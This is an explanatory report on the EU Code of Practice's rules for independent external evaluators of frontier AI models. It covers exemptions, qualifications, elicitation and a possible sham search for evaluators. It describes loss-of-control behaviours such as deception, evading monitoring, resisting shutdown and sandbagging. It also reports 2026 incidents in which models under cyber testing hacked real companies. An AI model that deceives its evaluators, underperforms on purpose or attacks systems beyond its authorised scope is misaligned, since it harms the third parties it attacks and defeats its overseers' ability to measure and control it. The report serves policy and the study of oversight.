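# Who qualifies as an independent external evaluator under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

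## The Code of Practice and the role of outside evaluators

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market (a "provider", in the Act's language). The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers with the most advanced models. It calls for people from outside the company to test such a model before it reaches the market, with two exceptions.

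The Code calls outside evaluators "independent external evaluators" and requires them to be "adequately qualified". The provider makes the first judgement on who fits that description, then explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Which models the rules cover

According to the European Commission's overview of the obligations, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps). Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

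The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced general-purpose models, and computing power is only a proxy for these. The risk must come from those capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. In an early set of questions and answers, the European Commission described systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models at a given time, or from other models with equivalent impact. The level of capability that counts as high-impact therefore rises as models improve.

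The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Where the duty to use outsiders comes from

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk duties beyond those that all providers share. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires them to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and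 documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. The article does not specify who has to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" means the recital allows for a provider that tests only with its own staff. A recital is one of the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself.

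Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories (the providers that sign the Code) to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the internal ones. According to The Decoder, the first draft already called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and listed the AI Office as one possible tester. The final appendix no longer gives the AI Office that role.

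As written, the Act requires evaluation, but the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code. The Act may still favour outside testing indirectly, because Article 55 ties evaluation to the state of the art. If most leading providers submit their models to outside testing because they signed the Code, a provider that relies entirely on its own staff may find it harder to argue that its protocols still meet that standard. The phrase "as appropriate" in the recital could support the same argument. But this is an inference from general wording, and a non-signatory with strong internal testing could reasonably dispute it.

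### What a signature changes

The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that enforcement for providers that adhere to the Code will focus on monitoring their adherence. A company can decline to sign the Code and so avoid committing to outside evaluation, but if it signs, the AI Office will check whether it keeps that commitment.

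However, the chapter's statement of objectives says that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. By contrast, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard (a technical norm that an EU standards body writes at the Commission's request) gets a legal presumption of conformity for the obligations the standard covers. Signatories may also withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and whenever the Code changes, signatories choose whether to sign the new version.

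Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider reports its measures to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code.

A provider that has not signed the Code does not breach it by using no outside evaluator. But a gap analysis would list the missing external evaluation, and the provider would have to explain what it does instead. The FAQ adds that non-signatories may face more requests for information, and more requests for access so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations, because the Office will know less about how they work. A company that stays out of the Code to avoid outside testing could therefore still be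 tested, by evaluators it had no part in choosing.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and some smaller firms. According to a separate note, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

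Except for xAI, the list of signatories does not show which chapters each company signed. The large developers probably signed all three, since the Commission singles out only xAI as an exception. This is less certain for small developers, because a provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may sign the Safety and Security chapter but does not need to. A company's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that it will ever hire an evaluator.

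Meta's position is easy to misread because the EU has more than one AI code. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported on 1 August that Meta had accepted a code of practice on transparency about AI-made content. That code is about telling the public which works are AI-made and has no bearing on external evaluation.

Companies that have not signed the Code are still subject to the Commission's oversight. In October 2026, the news site Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to requests it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many are non-signatories. A request does not imply a breach.

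### What evaluators test

Signatories have to work out for themselves which systemic risks a model carries, looking across public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four risks are on the list whatever that search turns up:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack with such weapons or materials, makes the attack worse, or contributes to an accident.
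- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The Code names deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

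The requirement in Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately, and evaluators need expertise in the particular risk they assess. A team of virologists with experience in testing models might be an excellent choice for the biological part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk but have little to offer on harmful manipulation.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people can get it to do with the right tools or prompts. The accepted methods that Samwald and colleagues list include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (testers playing the attacker), simulations and human uplift studies. In an uplift study on biological risk, for instance, researchers might give two groups of volunteers the same harmless task, chosen because it resembles a step in making a weapon. One group has the model and the other has only ordinary internet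 access. The difference between their results is an estimate of how much the model would help someone with bad intentions.

A compliance audit checks whether a company follows a law or its own written safety procedures. A recent example comes from the United States, where the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. As NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure they work, and an independent external auditor to assess them. An auditor could do much of this from policies, logs and interviews, without querying a model.

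The distinction between auditing and testing is not always clear in practice. Reuters, in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, relayed a White House statement that the companies would hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", which sounds closer to testing. The accord doesn't settle which the auditors will do, since it leaves open what standards they will apply and who will choose them.

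Appendix 3.5 of the Code covers model evaluation by outsiders. Auditors appear separately in Measure 8.1, on how a company divides responsibility for risk, which gives "third-party auditors" as an example of outside parties who can advise the board on whether its risk management is adequate. A signatory does not meet the requirement for external model evaluation by hiring an audit firm to give this advice. Nor can the board learn from an evaluator's report on biological risk whether staff followed the company's procedures.

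### Three groups of outside experts

Three different groups in the EU system are called "independent", and qualifying for one does not qualify someone for the others.

Evaluators that a provider engages work under the Code and can be individuals or organisations. The provider finds them, gives them access to the model and uses their results when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

**Experts whom the Commission appoints** work under the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The provider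 has no say in who tests, and the power applies whether or not the provider signed the Code. The rules for selecting these experts are in a regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

**The scientific panel** is a standing advisory body under Article 68. The European Commission's page on the panel lists 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods and on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models.

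The second and third groups overlap by design. The Commission may draw its Article 92 experts from the panel, and those it finds elsewhere must meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the rule that a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with such a provider during the term. An evaluator under the Code would normally fail that condition, since testing a company's unreleased model usually involves a contract with the company. The Code's test is instead whether the evaluator depends on that particular provider or is under its control.

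The Commission treats the requirements for evaluators under the Code as separate from those for the panel and for experts it appoints. The AI Office is still working out more detailed qualification and independence requirements for evaluators under the Code, and the Commission said in its call for workshop participants that the workshop on these requirements would not cover the criteria for the other two groups. Three of the people who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the panel. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so their membership does not qualify their employers to evaluate models under the Code.

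## When a provider must engage an outside evaluator

The Code requires a signatory to have an outside evaluator assess its model for every systemic risk it has identified, unless one of two exemptions in Appendix 3.5 applies (Samwald et al.). The first applies when the model is no riskier than a suitable earlier model. The second applies when the signatory started looking early for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one. A qualified evaluator has the right expertise and information security, and is willing to protect confidential information.

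A signatory checks these exemptions separately for each risk, which means at least four checks per model. It may need an outside team to test for cyber offence but not for biological risk.

The requirement is part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory completes before placing a model on the market and repeats when later developments mean it must update its Model Report. When repeating the assessment, the signatory does not have to redo work that is still appropriate to the model's risks. Signatories do not need an outside evaluator for the lighter tests, many of them automated, that they run during development at points set in advance, such as a given amount of training compute.

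### Models no riskier than an earlier one

The first exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer model". To use it, a signatory must first choose a "safe reference model" for comparison. Any model on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025 is a candidate. So is a newer model that has completed the full risk assessment with acceptable results, provided the AI Office has received its Model Report. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

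The Code presumes this knowledge when the signatory built the reference model itself. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A signatory that can only query another company's model over the internet would have to show that it knows enough, which would be hard.

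The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

- After working through the ways the risk could materialise, the signatory foresees no materially different scenario for the new model.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
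- The signatory knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

These tests suit smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, and minor updates. A new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessor at, say, finding software vulnerabilities will fail the benchmark test for cyber offence. If a model passes, the signatory also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release to study the same risk.

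In these comparisons, "model" means a single version. Companies often keep a "helpful-only" version, which has few or no safeguards and rarely refuses a request, alongside the version they sell. It makes sense to compare versions with similar safeguards. If a signatory compared the safeguarded version of its new model with the helpful-only version of the old one, a low score for the new model might reflect refusals more than a lack of capability.

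### Benchmark scores and the safety margin

Signatories must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in what they know about the reference model, but the Code gives no figure for the margin.

The error in a benchmark score depends largely on the number of test questions. Suppose two models each answer about 60% of 200 questions correctly. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, for each score and about 4.9 points for the difference between them, if the errors are independent. By the usual 95% standard, chance alone could account for a gap of nearly 10 points, or about 3 points with 2,000 questions. A tie on a short benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the new model is no more capable than the old one.

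This margin is in some tension with the leeway for negligible differences. A signatory may disregard a score slightly above the reference model's, but it must also consider that an equal score could hide a real increase. On a cautious reading, it can use the leeway only when its measurements are precise enough to show that any increase is small.

Here is an example with invented scores. A company wants to release a cheaper version of its flagship model, which outside evaluators have already tested for all four risks. It runs one benchmark per risk (in practice it would run several, and the new model would have to pass them all). It has decided to rely on a result only if the new model scores at least five points below the flagship.

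| Systemic risk | Flagship's score | New model's score | Other relevant change | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 62 | 54 | None known | Exempt |
| Cyber offence | 38 | 49 | None known | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 37 | Remembers users between conversations | Required |
| Loss of control | 40 | 39 | None known | Not exempt on this evidence |

The new model is exempt for CBRN, where it scores eight points lower and nothing else suggests a greater risk. For cyber offence it scores 11 points higher, which is more than a minor increase. Its manipulation score is lower, but it can remember what a person told it weeks ago and tailor its persuasion accordingly. If the benchmark consists of single conversations, the score is weak evidence about that ability. On loss of control, the one-point difference is within the company's margin. The company can run a larger test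 for a more precise result, or engage an evaluator.

If a serious incident shows that the flagship gives more help with biological weapons than its tests had indicated, the flagship no longer qualifies as a safe reference model for CBRN risk, and the cheaper model's exemption loses its basis. The company then has six months to find another qualifying reference model or complete everything it skipped for the cheaper model, including the outside evaluation. The six-month rule does not require the company to withdraw the cheaper model. But if the company concludes that this model's own risks are unacceptable, a separate rule requires it to act, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

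The Code is less clear on whether an exempt model can become the reference model for the next one. It treats the steps an exempt model skips as part of the full risk assessment, which suggests that such a model has not completed the assessment and does not qualify. On a looser reading, completing it with permitted exemptions would be enough. A company could then release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, and end up with one much more capable than the model outsiders tested. Comparing every new model with the last externally tested one would avoid this problem.

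### When a search fails

The second exemption is for a signatory that fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite making "early search efforts" and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of such an effort is a public call open for 20 business days, but a signatory could search in other ways, such as writing to every organisation that has published evaluations for the risk.

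The Code does not define "early", but it can only mean early relative to the release date. A call that opens three weeks before launch will still be running when the model goes on sale. Prompt notice gives evaluation teams time to free up staff and prepare tests.

A signatory that searches for an outside evaluator and finds none must still evaluate the risk with its own staff. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must also account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and keep a safety margin below each tier. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out all the model's capabilities.

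Say a company's next tier for cyber offence begins at a score of 60 on its internal tests. It normally keeps a margin of five points, so it treats any model that scores 55 or more as having reached the tier. Its new model scores 52, which would normally put it below the tier. Without an outside evaluation, the company doubles the margin to ten points, so the model counts as having reached the tier. The company must then add the tier's safeguards or hold the model back until it can show that the risk is acceptable. The numbers are again invented, and the Code doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be.

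### A calendar for the search and the evaluation

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most risks with most methods. This includes designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. With the 20-day call, the total is at least 40 business days, or eight weeks if there are no public holidays. A realistic plan also includes time to choose between applicants, sign a contract and set up access. The calendar below uses assumed lengths for these extra steps.

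| Business days | Step | Where the length comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | The public call is open | Example in the Code |
| 21–25 | The provider assesses applicants and notifies its choice | Assumption |
| 26–35 | Both sides agree terms, check security and set up access | Assumption |
| 36–55 | The evaluators prepare, run and analyse their tests | Suggested minimum in the Code |
| 56–60 | The provider weighs the results and completes its Model Report | Assumption |

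Under this plan, the provider opens its call for evaluators 12 weeks before release. The model can still be in training then, because applicants only need to know which risk they would test for and roughly when. The evaluators need a model to test from day 36. The provider must also confirm its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, by day 50, to meet the deadline of at least two weeks before release.

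If nobody suitable has applied by day 25, the provider still has two weeks to approach evaluators directly without moving the release date. A provider that opened its call only 20 business days before release would not have that extra time, and would find it harder to describe its search as early.

Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps, the next size up in EU law, can turn to the AI Office, which may offer support or resources to help them meet the requirement. Their size does not exempt them from outside evaluation, and the Code does not commit the AI Office to finding or paying for an evaluator. They may also put less detail in their Model Reports.

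### How the requirement changed during drafting

The drafters alternated between stricter and looser versions of the rule. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, the second to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025.

The Code's first draft called for independent testing before deployment but did not settle who could do it. The Decoder pointed out that testing firms would need expertise in the most advanced models and would have to keep what they learned confidential.

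*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) narrowed the requirement. Providers needed outside assessment before release only if they could not show that their model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market, or if they lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk themselves. A provider that searched in good faith but found no suitable assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why. The draft also introduced criteria for assessors: expertise in the risk, skill in model evaluation, information security and independence from the provider. Assessors recognised by the AI Office would also qualify.

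The drafters said they were responding to opposing demands. Providers had told them that evaluators were still few, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become de facto pre-approval. Others wanted mandatory testing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving outside evaluators computing budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access on request. It preferred to allow other methods, such as bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws.

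The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, required outside assessment by default for every systemic risk the provider identified. It exempted models that were similarly safe or that derived safely from an earlier model, as well as providers that could not find an evaluator despite their best efforts, including a public call of at least two weeks. The drafters postponed the start of the duty to 2 November 2025 because of continuing complaints about the shortage of evaluators. A provider could reject an evaluator who would not protect confidential information, even if that left it with none. The draft also specified what would count as expertise, such as a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years' work in the field.

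Industry groups were still unhappy. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported complaints that the external assessments were "burdensome". A second submission in the lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that they should be voluntary. It cited Recital 114 of the Act, which allows internal or external testing, and said the science of evaluation was too immature to be sure that outside tests were valid. It also opposed fixed credentials because they might exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. It said the Code should only encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions were all met: the model added risk, the provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. In the second draft, either of the first two conditions had been enough to trigger the duty.

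On the other side, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper from the European think tank Interface, that outside assessment should be the default. They would exempt only a provider that finds no qualified assessor in a four-week search. Their main reason was conflict of interest. Testers have a lot of discretion over how they test a general-purpose model, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to use that discretion in its own favour. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit motives undermined internal checks. They also expected a firm rule to create demand, which would attract new evaluators and make outside expertise cheaper for small providers.

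Soder and Oueslati supported their case by citing the EU's Digital Services Act, which subjects very large online platforms to outside scrutiny every year even though that field is also young. The Act shows that EU lawmakers have been willing to require outside checks before a market of assessors has matured. It is weaker evidence that enough people can test frontier models, because the platform reviews are compliance audits. Their examples of syringes and boilers have a similar weakness, since assessors of those products can rely on established technical standards.

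The final text, published four months later, keeps outside evaluation as the default. The two-week call became 20 business days, the same length as the search that Interface had proposed, though this does not prove that Interface's paper was the reason. The grace period disappeared. In other respects the final version is easier on providers:

- A new model may have extra features, as long as they do not foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The third draft ruled out any additional modalities (such as image or audio input), capabilities or affordances (what a model can do with the tools and access it has).
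- Models from before 10 July 2025 can serve as reference models. The earlier cut-off was 2 May.
- Outsiders have to conduct model evaluations, whereas the third draft called for broader assessments of systemic risk that included them.

The drafters also dropped the option of choosing an assessor recognised by the AI Office. Interface had wanted an accreditation scheme. Without one, a signatory has to judge each candidate itself.

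### Whether a provider can fail on purpose

The Code has no rules on where a provider must publish its call for evaluators, how much the work should pay, or what the provider must do if a qualified applicant asks for better terms. A provider that doesn't want outsiders to test its model could therefore run a search that is bound to fail. It could post the call in August on a page few people read, offer a fee no serious team would accept, or set conditions only a large consultancy could meet.

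The 20-day call is only an example of an early effort, so posting one does not prove that the effort was genuine. Signatories also accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A provider that rejected a qualified evaluator over a small price difference would struggle to claim that it had been unable to appoint one, especially since it must justify the exemption in its Model Report. Rejecting a candidate who refuses to protect confidential information would not weaken that claim, because such a candidate is not qualified.

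A provider that searches for an outside evaluator and fails to find one must account for the added uncertainty, but it decides how. This is a weaker safeguard than an outside evaluation, because the provider could widen its safety margin only slightly and release the model on schedule. A provider that expects bad results from an outside evaluation might therefore prefer that its search fail.

The exemption may still be worth keeping, because in 2025 a rule without one could have done more harm. There were few capable evaluators, so companies' release dates would have depended on when a handful of teams were available, which is close to the pre-approval system that providers feared. Some companies would probably have hired whoever was free. The exemption should also become harder to use as the number of qualified evaluators grows. Even Soder and Oueslati, who wanted the stricter rule, kept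 an exemption for failed searches in their proposal.

The main remaining weakness is the terms of the search. A public call has an advantage over private enquiries here because evaluators can read the terms and apply. If the provider later claims that no qualified team was available, evaluators it turned away can dispute this with the AI Office.

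## Checking expertise, security and confidentiality

Once candidates come forward, the signatory has to check whether each one meets the three conditions for being "adequately qualified": expertise, information security and confidentiality. Independence from the provider is a separate requirement.

### Knowledge of the risk and skill in testing

To meet the expertise condition, an evaluator needs significant knowledge of the risk as well as skill and experience in testing models. A microbiologist can tell which steps in growing a pathogen most beginners fail at, and therefore which answers from a model would help an attacker. Someone who has tested many models can tell whether a model gave a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the prompt was badly worded. Few people can do both, so Samwald and colleagues ask in Appendix 3.4 for teams that combine technical expertise with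 knowledge of the risk.

The same appendix lists three "indicative qualifications". Each is useful evidence but leaves something to follow up.

| Indicative qualification | What it may not show |
|---|---|
| A PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk | Whether the person has ever tested a model |
| Having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used | Whether the method still works on current models |
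| Three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or a related field | Whether the work involved measuring anything |

### Whether the list binds outside teams

The list can reasonably be read as applying to external evaluators. Appendix 3.4 covers "the teams responsible for conducting the model evaluations", without limiting this to employees. Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators work "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the list. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' practices with the Code, summarises the two appendices together as requiring external evaluators to have academic or professional expertise.

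However, Appendix 3.5 has its own definition of adequate qualification and refers to Appendix 3.4 only for access, information, time and other resources. The rules on Model Reports also link Appendix 3.4 to internal teams and Appendix 3.5 to external ones.

The dispute matters less than it seems because the list is "indicative". Even for internal teams, it gives examples of good evidence and sets no minimum. A self-taught security researcher with a strong record of finding serious vulnerabilities could qualify without a degree or a publication. Conversely, a virologist with a PhD who has never tested a model matches the list but fails Appendix 3.5, which requires experience in conducting model evaluations.

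The better reading is therefore that the list is guidance for choosing an outside team, but the choice ultimately depends on Appendix 3.5. The list still matters in practice because the signatory must explain its choice of evaluator in the Model Report. Choosing a team with two of the listed qualifications is easy to explain, while choosing one with none is much harder.

### Why one organisation may qualify for one risk only

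Loss of control and biological weapons show why the Code judges expertise separately for each risk.

To test for loss of control, a team might give a model a long task on a simulated company network and check whether it evades monitoring or resists shutdown. The team needs engineers who can build the simulation and read thousands of lines of transcript for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. The field is young, so many good candidates will rely on the allowance for equivalent experience, for example in machine learning or computer security.

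A biological evaluation needs people who can judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. If it includes an uplift study, it also needs someone who can recruit volunteers and run a controlled experiment safely. Some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise.

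An organisation known for excellent work on loss of control may employ no biologists. If it hires some or brings in a partner, the signatory should look at the people who will do the biological work and give little weight to the organisation's general reputation.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is a single entry in the Code but covers at least three scientific fields. Biologists can't say much about nuclear material, so a signatory that engages only biologists should either find experts for the other fields or explain why biology accounts for most of the CBRN risk from its model.

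### The quality of work an evaluator must deliver

Outside evaluations have to meet the same scientific standard as the signatory's own, which has three parts in Appendix 3.1.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test as run. Evaluators can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs and close reading of what the model did. They also need to keep test questions and answers out of the model's training data, since a model trained on them will score too high.

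External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A model that breaks into an undefended simulated network might still fail against a company with a security team. Evaluators should document such differences so that readers can judge how far the result applies outside the test.

Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, so the evaluator has to keep good records. It may also have to let the AI Office see its code and data through a secure channel.

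Appendix 3.2 adds a requirement on elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show all it can do. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who can try five times and tell when one has worked would succeed about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but an evaluator who reports only the 20% still underestimates the threat.

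Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. If the signatory's risk scenario involves a criminal group with good programmers, the evaluators have to work at that group's level, which could mean retraining the model or connecting it to hacking tools. Their tests also have to match how the signatory expects customers to use the model. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of what developers already report, including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests and results over five attempts in CBRN tests.

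Evaluators must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly because it has detected a test ("sandbagging").

A past report on the same risk is the best evidence on all these points. It should give sample sizes, describe what the team tried when the model failed, and state what the test could not measure. A list of benchmark scores with no account of failed runs is a bad sign. Signatories can settle their standards before they need an evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote an example framework for the Code that has separate sections on qualified teams and rigorous evaluations (METR, 2025).

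### Information security

An evaluator must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place", but the Code names no standard or certificate for evaluators. It is more specific about signatories, who must choose which attackers to protect their models against and adopt a long list of measures. In their Model Reports, they explain how far these measures follow international standards or other guidance, such as a RAND report on securing model weights (parameters).

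The appropriate level of security depends on what the evaluator will hold. A team that queries the model through a provider's interface has to protect login details, test materials and results. If the team runs the model on its own hardware, it also has to protect the parameters, which a thief could copy and use without any safeguards.

In that second situation, the signatory's own security target is a sensible benchmark for the evaluator's security. Signatories must at least consider outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If an evaluator's servers could not withstand such a group, attackers could target them instead of the signatory's. Contractors who might gain access to unreleased parameters also need background checks, and the Code's promise of access for outside evaluators does not override that requirement.

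As evidence of their security, software suppliers commonly offer customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. The Code requires neither, and a small team of academics could have sound security without them. If a candidate has one, the signatory should check its scope, because a certificate for the office network may not cover the servers that run the tests.

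These documents mostly concern keeping attackers out. Events in 2026 showed that evaluators also need to keep the model in.

### When models under test reached real companies

In July and August 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Many of the cases involved Irregular, a private firm that builds and runs such tests for developers. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies, and the test computers should have had no internet connection but did.

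Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs, the earliest from April, in which a model gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with Irregular that neither side had noticed. It wrote that both could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran, and that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

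On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testers, Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had identified incidents with its models. In Irregular's case, OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment and said that its model had mistaken a real website for the fictional target of the same name (quoted in Willison, 2026, *5th August 2026*). According to CyberScoop, OpenAI planned to review its third-party testing procedures, with a focus on higher-risk evaluations.

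Meta also attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a statement quoted by The News, it said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) focused on the developer's role in a letter to Meta, questioning the company's own containment, its real-time monitoring and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

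Google's case became public only in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported that the company had confirmed a Wall Street Journal story about a test Irregular ran in May. Google said its Gemini model had mistaken the three companies' sites for part of the exercise and had stopped each time before doing further damage. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather Adkins said the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with the tester on changes to its processes.

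In August, Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the problem came from one test scenario, whose fictional company name happened to match a real web address. Its staff had missed the match, and internet access had been on unintentionally. Irregular disabled the test, reviewed its logs and said those affected had been notified. It promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers.

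Outside experts criticised Irregular's postmortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quoted Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." The post gave no total number of incidents, no dates for the fixes and no way to verify them. The post also seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

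### What the incidents mean for the security condition

Reading "information security" to cover only the protection of information fits poorly with the Code's purpose. Under that reading, a test that lets a model attack a stranger's website could comply. The Code's security measures for signatories' own models also include isolating them in sandboxes. A signatory would find it hard to defend an evaluator that secures its files but leaves the network connection open during tests. Failing to contain a model also casts doubt on the candidate's skill in testing, since a model that is attacking the wrong target is no longer being measured on the intended task.

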